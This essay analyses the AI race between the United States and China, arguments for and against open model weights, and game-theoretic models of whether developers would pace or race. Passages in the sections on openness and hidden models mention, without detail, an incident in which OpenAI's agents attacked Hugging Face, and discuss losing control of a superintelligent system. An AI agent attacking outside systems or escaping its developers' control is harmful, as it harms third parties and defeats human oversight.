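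Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a national race to superintelligence but argue that they don't justify racing. They suppose that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. They also suppose that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

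A government that understood this would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the project was finished, even at some risk of nuclear war. The leading country can't rely on its rival's ignorance to avoid this danger, because the argument for racing assumes that the rival knows what is at stake. The project would also be too large to hide. The rival might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the leader would not have a secure lead.

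The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other countries to build their own, and such fast growth would also make it hardest for its developers to keep control. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded the system would have enormous power at home as well as abroad. Aschenbrenner wanted an American victory partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule, but an American monopoly on superintelligence could lead to dictatorship in the United States.

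Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing against a rival at 1 and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it expects the rival to hold back, it does best by holding back too. It races only if it expects the rival to race. The remedy is a way for each side to check what the other is doing.

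In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect countries to act against a rival that seems about to win. They describe responses ranging from spying and cyberattacks on training to physical strikes on data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could discourage any country from trying to dominate the others, much as nuclear weapons discourage invasion. If they are right, a large national lead would be hard to keep, because rivals would try hardest to destroy it just as it became decisive.

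There are good reasons to doubt that countries would go so far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that cyberattacks might not stop a project and that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. A nuclear power would also hesitate to bomb another's data centres over an activity that seemed harmless. But the danger would rise if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

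In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could make a nuclear-armed country safe to attack, because the attacker could not rehearse a first strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, winning the AI race is worth less than Aschenbrenner believes, and a rival has less reason to start a war to prevent another country from winning. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing the ability to retaliate could still lead to an attack.

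Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, gives the strongest security argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She argues that faster and more open development would shorten this period. A race could plausibly bring speed, but it is hard to imagine openness when each side has every reason to hide its progress.

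These objections apply mainly to a race for a single decisive technology. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without such a race. Anthropic similarly describes a contest with no finish line. But it also hopes for a future in which America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression, and an advantage that large could frighten China for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei doesn't explain how far ahead the country needs to be, in which abilities, or how China would respond.

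### Whether China is in the race

The case for a national lead assumes that China would build superintelligence if America held back. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, disputes this. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Some believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit from the policies it supports.

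According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which takes up his argument, China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest that it is racing. Neither side has adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and a US government determined to win at all costs would hardly have loosened its chip controls. But China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States was racing.

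Anthropic answers that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips and is determined to lead. It also describes Chinese policy as focused on spreading AI through the economy and into robots. A government could do all this without trying to build superintelligence, so the evidence doesn't show whether China is trying to build it. It is also weak evidence of what China's leaders would do if superintelligence began to look close.

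Chinese officials reject the way Amodei describes the contest. In a September 2026 essay, he called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Asked about Amodei's warnings, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance, according to the Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

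Chinese analysts have made a more specific complaint. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, noted that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen America's lead. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at a Beijing university, thinks the talk of safety hides a wish to preserve American dominance. Both were speaking to the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, so their comments are better evidence of the official position than of the range of opinion in China. But Xiang is right that Amodei's plan includes both seeking China's cooperation and trying to slow it down.

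Anthropic thinks China will be more willing to make a deal on safety when America is well ahead. An American lead might encourage China to bargain, but it also gives China a reason to suspect that any deal is meant to keep it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any agreement that would leave it permanently in second place.

### How much caution a lead can buy

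A developer with a seven-month lead could take extra care by stopping for seven months, or by working at half speed for fourteen, before its rival caught up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. America's present lead is too short to allow that much time. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028 might be long enough, but a country that used all of it would end up in the close race that Anthropic wants to avoid.

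A leader loses less of its lead by slowing down if the follower depends on it. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and works at half speed for a year. If its rival keeps up full speed, the lead shrinks to one month. But if half of the rival's progress comes from distilling the leader's models or copying its ideas, the rival slows down too, and the lead shrinks only to four months. *America First* suggests on similar grounds that American companies could slow down together without losing their lead. The contribution of distillation, though uncertain, therefore matters for a second reason. The more Chinese developers rely on it, the less of their lead American developers lose by being careful.

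Hostility makes a lead less useful. In Armstrong's model, the more enmity there is between teams, the larger the lead a team needs before it can be completely safe. Persuading Americans that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic, and the Chinese that an American victory would be, therefore increases the lead that either country needs before it can be careful.

The United States can use its lead over China to be more careful only if its own companies slow down together. Anthropic's closest rivals are American, so if it paused for seven months, OpenAI or Google could pass it long before a Chinese company did. Amodei, the best-known advocate of the race to the top, no longer thinks that setting a good example is enough. In his September plan, he asks companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments, and in his November essay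 he proposes putting speed limits into law.

It is also unclear whether the leader would give up any of its lead for safety. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. A country that slowed down for safety would probably see its lead shrink or stop growing, unless its rivals slowed down too. Anthropic also has other uses for the lead, such as setting international rules, strengthening cyber defences and winning customers abroad, all of which are reasons to keep the whole lead. The Global Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, observed in September that Anthropic had urged the industry to slow down but had not slowed its own work.

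Much safety work needs only a small lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates propose would change America's position by only 1% or 2%. If that is roughly right, fear of China is a poor reason to reject these measures. His estimate covers neither a complete pause, which most of its supporters want only if China joins, nor the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

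## The argument for making advanced AI broadly available

Advocates of broad access don't want any company or country to have a commanding lead in AI, however careful it is. OpenAI began with this idea. When it launched in December 2015, its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the technology journalist Steven Levy why they planned to give their work away. Musk thought it was probably better to have many AIs than a few, particularly if each acted as an extension of a person's will. Altman wanted AI to be available to everyone, instead of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

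Levy asked whether they would also be empowering Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and he expected that many AI systems would likewise work to stop an occasional bad actor. But if a single system dominated and it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it.

In May 2015, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' messages, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI therefore started from the same premise as Amodei's argument for having careful companies develop AI, but it planned to share what it built.

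### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander replied within a week on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Musk and Altman were wrong to focus on Dr. Evil, who can misuse a superintelligence only if he can control it. Alexander doubted that anyone would control the first one. He was more afraid of Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and doesn't bother with safety. A careful Dr. Good needs extra time for testing, and he has that time only if he knows things that Dr. Amoral doesn't. If Dr. Good publishes his work, any Dr. Amoral in the world can download it, skip the testing and finish first.

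The objection is strongest if AI improves very suddenly. Alexander imagined a system that is as clever as a cow in January and far beyond any human by February, which would leave no time for other people's AIs to balance it. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control, because the main question would then be who controlled it. But he thought the danger of monopoly was modest in that case, since governments can regulate or break up a company whose power grows slowly. A company could overpower a government only if its AI became very powerful very fast, and he thought sharing would be most dangerous under those same conditions.

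So far, rivals have usually caught up with each new model within months, which is closer to the slow progress that suits Musk and Altman's plan. But controlling AI has been harder than they implied, as OpenAI's own agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face. AI that could improve itself might also still bring the sudden jump Alexander feared.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing power, which would put it beyond the reach of most careless people, and he wanted to turn public opinion against large secret projects. Training a leading model has indeed become very expensive, but running a finished one costs far less. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to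 Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

### Different kinds of openness

A developer can keep its code secret and still tell outsiders what its models can do and how it makes them safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assessed these kinds of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought developers should share safety techniques, as long as this didn't reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and how it makes decisions, because rivals who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to rush. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but it might also spur competitors on. He was most doubtful about sharing source code and scientific results.

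Bostrom reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more teams will be working close to the frontier. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months after everything else is ready. A developer with a one-month lead can't spend six months on safety without letting a competitor pass it. It also can't adopt a safety mechanism that makes its AI a hundred times slower. The more teams there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI would help create more close competitors by publishing its results.

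Sharing could also make rivals less hostile. Bostrom argued that developers who are confident of sharing in the benefits of AI, even if they lose the race, have less reason to put speed before safety. Armstrong's model of two teams, in which a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a safety of 0.5, allows a rough comparison of the two effects. If openness halves the lead, safety falls to 0.25. But if it halves the enmity as well, safety stays at 0.5. Openness about code clearly reduces the lead, while its effect on enmity depends on whether rivals believe the sharing will continue. (One later mathematical model finds that full openness slows a race.)

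It is hard for a project to convince others that it will share advanced AI. Bostrom noted that being open early has little downside, because other people would probably have made the same discoveries by the time AI became dangerous. A project could therefore start open and close later. But a project that keeps this option can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and such a promise was one of the main reasons for being open.

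### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's founders had privately kept that option open. In January 2016, a few weeks after the Levy interview, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk by email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

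A longer extract on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2024) shows that Sutskever's reasoning was close to Alexander's. Sutskever argued that if AI took off suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He still wanted to share everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

OpenAI became less open with successive models. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but at first published only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a service. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it was trained, citing competition and safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much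 each reason mattered, since the secrecy also protected OpenAI's revenue.

The success of DeepSeek's open-weight models then changed the commercial situation. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on this question, and in August it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could download the two models, modify them and use them commercially. OpenAI said the models would help organisations that couldn't afford its paid ones. But two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing the weights.

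More capable models have given OpenAI a stronger safety reason to keep the weights of its best models private. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that the company's Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before release. That requirement is very hard to meet with open weights, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

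### Meta's changes of position

By then Meta had become the best-known American advocate of open models. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be cheaper and safer, and would free developers from dependence on a few suppliers. (By open source he meant open weights.) He also had a business reason, since Meta didn't sell access to its models and so lost less revenue by giving them away than OpenAI would have.

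A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he was more cautious. He still wanted to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot. Fortune (2026) noted that Muse Spark was even less available than its rivals' paid models, because only selected partners could connect their own software to it. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

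In an August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg returned to the subject and promised to resume open releases. At the same time, Meta launched Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta would not say whether it would open its newest model, Muse Spark 1.3. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, with limits on commercial use and additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks.

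Meta's practice has therefore varied much more than its arguments, and the company has been most open when openness suited its business. This gives readers a reason to doubt its promises about future models, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong. Zuckerberg's essay is the fullest recent statement of those arguments by the head of a major developer.

### Many holders can check one another

Zuckerberg doesn't think anyone can build a single superintelligence that is good for everybody, because people disagree about what is good and the system would have to favour some values over others. He would instead rely on competing interests to restrain each other, as they do in a democracy or a market. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. In his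 view, the most dangerous possibility is that leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could then check theirs.

The example of the lawyers leaves out computing power. Two people with the same AI lawyer are not equal if one of them can afford to run a thousand copies for a month. Bostrom argued in 2017 that hardware matters more when everyone has the same algorithms, so power over AI tends to follow existing wealth and political power. Someone who trusts governments and established institutions more than AI companies might prefer that, but it doesn't give everybody an equal share.

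Zuckerberg recognises an extreme version of the problem, in which an AI that could improve itself might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while letting ordinary people direct most of it. But the balance of power would then depend on a few large companies keeping that commitment, and broad access was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

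It is also uncertain whether having many AIs would protect people from AI itself. Bostrom observed that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. If the AIs are copies of one model, they may all have the same fault. Zuckerberg would like several labs to build models with different values, which might help, but open weights could reduce that variety by encouraging many developers to build on the same few models.

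### Defenders get the same tools as attackers

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the owners of computer systems would use it to find and repair their own weaknesses first. He adds that companies, including Hugging Face, had recently used open models to deal with security incidents.

Zuckerberg's argument requires defenders to have an advantage over attackers. He expects them to run the same models on more computing power, and sometimes to have better models too, just as the police and the army are better equipped than criminals. He also wants developers to give the government early versions of new models, before training is complete, so that it can secure critical systems. This is a form of staged access similar to Project Glasswing. He differs from Anthropic mainly in wanting the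 public to get the finished model with little or no delay.

The length of that delay matters because defenders remain vulnerable until they install a repair. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same faulty program, and a new model lets anyone find the fault. If 990 of them install a repair in time, an attacker can still choose among the other ten. Broad access helps most where repairs are quick and nearly everyone installs them, and whether releasing models favours defence would depend mainly on those two conditions.

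Biology is a harder case. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but extremely expensive to protect against. If such a microorganism is possible, the danger grows with the number of people who can make it, however many of them are good. Zuckerberg is less confident here than about cybersecurity. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he suggests controlling physical materials and approving new treatments faster. He would change course if harmful examples began to appear, but the first example could be a disastrous epidemic.

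Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed selectively speeding up technologies that make defence easier, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He shares the fear of concentrated power, but his approach doesn't require developers to release every model. In 2025 he also discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, in case weaker measures were not enough.

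Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend broad access because they think restrictions won't last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that as it gets cheaper to build a model of any given ability, keeping it from bad actors requires ever stricter controls, which concentrate power. They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. For instance, a model writing a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Their argument is persuasive for harms like fraud, which society can survive while it improves its defences. It depends on AI spreading slowly enough to allow this, and they expect it will.

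### Outsiders can find and repair faults

Advocates often compare open models with open-source software, which Zuckerberg considers more secure because more people can find and fix its weaknesses. Bostrom argued that outsiders could help with safety because they are less likely to share a developer's optimism. A developer soon finds out if its AI is less capable than it thought, because the AI fails at its tasks, but it can go on for much longer wrongly believing that the AI is safe. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving the company's product.

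Open weights help with this because researchers can study what happens inside a model, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments without asking the developer's permission. But the comparison with software is imperfect, because a programmer can often find the line of code that causes a fault, whereas a model's behaviour arises from billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Even if researchers correct a dangerous behaviour in Muse Spark Open, a person who wants that behaviour can keep using the old copy.

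Viktoriya Krakovna, in *Clopen AI* (2016), asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that AI safety researchers disagree. A developer can provide much of the benefit of inspection without giving everybody the weights. For example, it could publish its safety methods and let selected researchers examine the model under supervision, but it would then be choosing its own critics.

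### Prices fall and benefits spread

Once a developer has trained a model, letting another person use it costs only the computing power to run it. Bostrom explained that free release therefore spreads the benefits quickly, because people pay close to that cost instead of a monopolist's price. Open weights have this effect because companies compete to host the same model. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open as a service on the day of its release, so customers could choose a host by price and speed.

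Alexander doubted that only the rich would benefit from AI, because software is almost free to copy and Google Search costs its users nothing. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2015, because an AI agent working for hours can use a lot of expensive computing power, while a search costs very little to provide. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction to set the price of additional use. A free version might be enough for a student who wants a tutor, but a business competing with a much richer one would still be at a disadvantage.

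Low prices also make it unclear who will pay to develop the next model. Bostrom warned that developers may invest less in research if they can't profit from the results, though a company can still profit by selling something that goes with its free product. Meta can do this through its advertising business, but a developer that earns its money by selling access to its models can't. Less investment might be an advantage to anyone who thinks AI is developing too fast.

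### Independence from a few suppliers

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and customers everywhere lost two models at once. The same month, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). Customers who had done nothing wrong had to wait for the government to decide, while organisations that had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

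Governments also worry about depending on AI companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought the US defence department could reasonably have refused to use Anthropic's models because it didn't want to depend on a private company that might cut it off in a dispute over terms of use. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 supported open models partly because they let start-ups avoid dependence on a closed supplier and let businesses and agencies keep sensitive data on their own machines. The administration also hoped that American open models would become a global standard, though it left each developer to decide whether to release one.

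That hope shows that countries also see open models as a source of influence. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that two new American models, Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's Beam, roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without them, according to Lambert, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Mistral, the main European developer of open models, announced Mistral Large 4 the same week but had not yet released its weights.

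BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that in August Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models to help them compete with Chinese ones. He wants more freedom to train on data and on other models' outputs, and opposes restricting foreign open models. He also supports chip export controls to slow foreign labs, and says that even a two-month lead is valuable. Releasing open models conflicts with slowing foreign labs, because Chinese developers can download Meta's weights too. In 2024 he argued that China would probably steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mostly hurt America's friends.

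China's developers have their own reasons to release their models openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that sharing work earns respect and attracts talented people. But Chinese authorities have since discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If they stopped the release of new weights, users abroad who need an up-to-date model would again depend on a foreign government's decision.

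A supporter of open-source AI interviewed by Chan and Ortutay (2026) agreed that shared access helps protect public systems from hackers, but said that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the AI was fully open. He wanted as much competition as possible. Users who have a model's weights can keep using that model, but they still rely on its developer for the next one unless they can choose among several developers.

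### When a service is enough

Much of what Zuckerberg promises is a service. Meta would run the personal agents, limit what they may do and decide how much people get for free. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* (2026) objects that using an agent that belongs to one of the world's largest platforms is different from controlling one. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information, but Meta could still change or withdraw the agent. Some of the arguments for broad access require only a cheap service, while others require people to have access to the model's weights.

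| Argument | What a public service can provide | What open weights add |
|---|---|---|
| People check one another | Similar tools for most people | A check on the supplier, and on any government that can give it orders |
| Defenders get good tools | Help with finding and repairing flaws | Use on isolated systems, and for work the service refuses |
| Outsiders find faults | Tests of how the model behaves, within the supplier's rules | Study of the model's internal workings, and independent repairs |
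| Prices fall | Low prices if several suppliers compete | Competition among companies that host the same model |
| Users stay independent | A choice of suppliers | Continued use after a supplier withdraws the model |

The case for releasing model weights is strongest when the danger comes from the supplier or the government behind it. A hosted service can provide nearly all the everyday benefits of advanced AI while letting the developer cut off a user who is trying to build a weapon. But the developer could use the same control to cut off a political opponent, and no technical design can prevent that while still letting the developer block the weapon builder.

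Some developers compromise by releasing weights only for models that are behind their best. This gives users a model nobody can take away and defenders some time to prepare. But it does little to restrain the leading labs, which keep stronger models for themselves. Zuckerberg considers their doing so the most dangerous situation.

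## Whether rivals would slow down if others did

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard if everyone wants it.

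Both answers are consistent with almost any race, because even in a prisoner's dilemma everyone would prefer all stopping to all continuing. It would tell us more to know what a developer would do if its rivals had already stopped and it was free to continue.

### Two kinds of game

In the earlier example, each courier ran the red lights whatever the other did, because most of the danger fell on pedestrians. Suppose instead that a crash would close the street to both couriers. The expected cost is $6 a trip to each of them, whether one runs the lights or both do. The $10 bonus still goes to whoever arrives first, so a courier can expect the following from each trip:

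| | The other courier stops | The other courier runs the lights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the lights | $5 | −$6 |
| Run the lights | $4 | −$1 |

Each courier now does best by matching the other, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both stop and one in which both run. Katzke and Futerman see this trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in a race to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* says the case for racing instead assumes that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

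Even in a trust dilemma, the couriers can need a lot of trust. With a shared cost of $6, a courier should stop only if the other is at least 83% likely to stop. With a shared cost of $10, a 50% chance is enough. If the cost is only $4, running the lights alone brings $6, which is more than the $5 from stopping together, so the couriers face a prisoner's dilemma again. Whether rivals can trust each other therefore depends partly on how much danger they share.

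Askell and colleagues point out that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. They add that a prisoner's dilemma can become more like a stag hunt when the same players interact repeatedly, because a player who cheats can expect retaliation later. AI developers do interact repeatedly, since they release new models every few months and can change their plans in response to each other.

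### A race with a safety threshold

The same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh, model this kind of repeated rivalry in a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In their model, two companies can each work at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

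While both companies are at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once either is above it, both face a hazard, *λ*, the rate at which a disaster might strike and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard depends only on the more advanced company, so a company gains no protection by staying behind. Each company's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both companies' profits rise when they advance together.

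Suppose both start exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed *g* and face no danger. Their profits then grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*). If they discount future profits at rate *r*, the value of pacing forever, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If they race, their profits grow at the faster rate *α* − *β*, but a disaster could end them at any moment. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as extra discounting, so racing forever is worth

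1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the expression under its line is no larger, which simplifies to

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by slowing down together, and the left-hand side is the danger they avoid. If *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.1, the hazard must be at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per period. With periods of a year, that is roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. (If the hazard grows as the companies move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

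### When racing is the only outcome

In this example, the companies can't keep pacing if the hazard is below 0.1. A company that races alone faces the same danger as if both raced, because the danger depends on the leader, and it earns at least as much, because its rival is weaker. Each company can therefore guarantee itself at least what it would get if both raced, and when the hazard is this low, that is more than it would get from pacing.

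Between 0.1 and 0.15, pacing and racing are both equilibria. The companies would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen just by slowing down, because a rival that keeps racing soon takes the lead and the danger returns. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

When the hazard is above 0.15, which is (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not, because even a leader facing a determined racer gains by slowing down for a while. The higher limit contains *α* instead of *α* − *β* because a leader that slows down alone loses the benefit of its own progress, and its rival's progress doesn't slow to offset that loss.

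More danger therefore makes restraint easier, as it does for the couriers. Faster safety research has the same effect. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.04 and 0.06, because companies that keep to the safe pace give up less growth. The companies in the model care only about their profits. If they gave any weight to harm to others, they would keep to the safe pace at lower levels of danger too.

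The companies also have to start soon enough. If they are already above the threshold, they must pause until safety catches up, while still facing the hazard and losing growth. In the example, with a hazard of 0.12 and a discount rate of 0.3, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply the companies would be willing to wait up to about five months. If safety needed longer to catch up, they would rather race. A developer that thinks safety research is years behind has more reason to want a pause, but this model suggests its competitors would be less likely to join one for the sake of their profits.

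The model also assumes that both companies know how large the hazard is. Real developers disagree about this, and one that thinks the danger is small would race even if all its rivals preferred to pace.

### Hidden models and late news

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, so it discovers secret racing after a delay. A company that races during the delay builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay. With *g* = 0.5 and a delay of a year, it is six months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but the cheater keeps its lead and the extra profit until a disaster occurs.

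When the hazard is between the two limits, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. In the example, with a hazard of 0.12 and a discount rate of 0.3, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 2.4 years. With a hazard of 0.105, barely enough to make pacing worthwhile, it is about six months. Outside evaluators who track a company's internal progress could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their calculation assumes that a model poses no danger until the company deploys it, so it leaves out accidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

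*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can each stop racing only once, and permanently. News that one has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, neither company gains by stopping first, because it would spend too long falling behind while the danger continued. There is then an equilibrium in which both race until disaster is certain. This equilibrium does not exist if news travels faster, although each company would still prefer the other to stop first.

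However, faster news that a rival has stopped can do harm when each company suspects that the other will never stop. If a company plans to stop first and hopes its rival will follow, faster news helps because the rival can follow sooner. But if both plan to stop on the same date, faster news gives each a reason to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger is extreme and each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. With one-year periods, the companies can stop together if news takes longer than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile. A little monitoring could therefore be worse than none when trust is this low, but at higher levels of trust it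 only helps.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is usually more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once and only one team wins, so a rival has no later chance to reward restraint or punish cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company keeps seeing what the other is doing and can react, and the company in second place still earns money.

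The two models also differ in what developers learn about their rivals, which is how capable they are in Armstrong's model and whether they are keeping to the agreed pace in Fudenberg and Koh's. An evaluator might be able to confirm that a company is below an agreed limit without revealing how far below. That would help companies keep to the pace without showing the leader exactly how much safety it could cut and still win.

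Which model fits better depends mainly on whether one developer can gain a permanent lead. Developers have usually caught up with each other within months, which leaves plenty of time to react to a cheater. But if the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement could pull ahead for good, its rivals would have no useful way to retaliate, and Armstrong's model would fit better.

### Three developers and a common rule

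*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantitatively models a race among three developers. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research continues throughout, and each year of it reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches the most dangerous stages.

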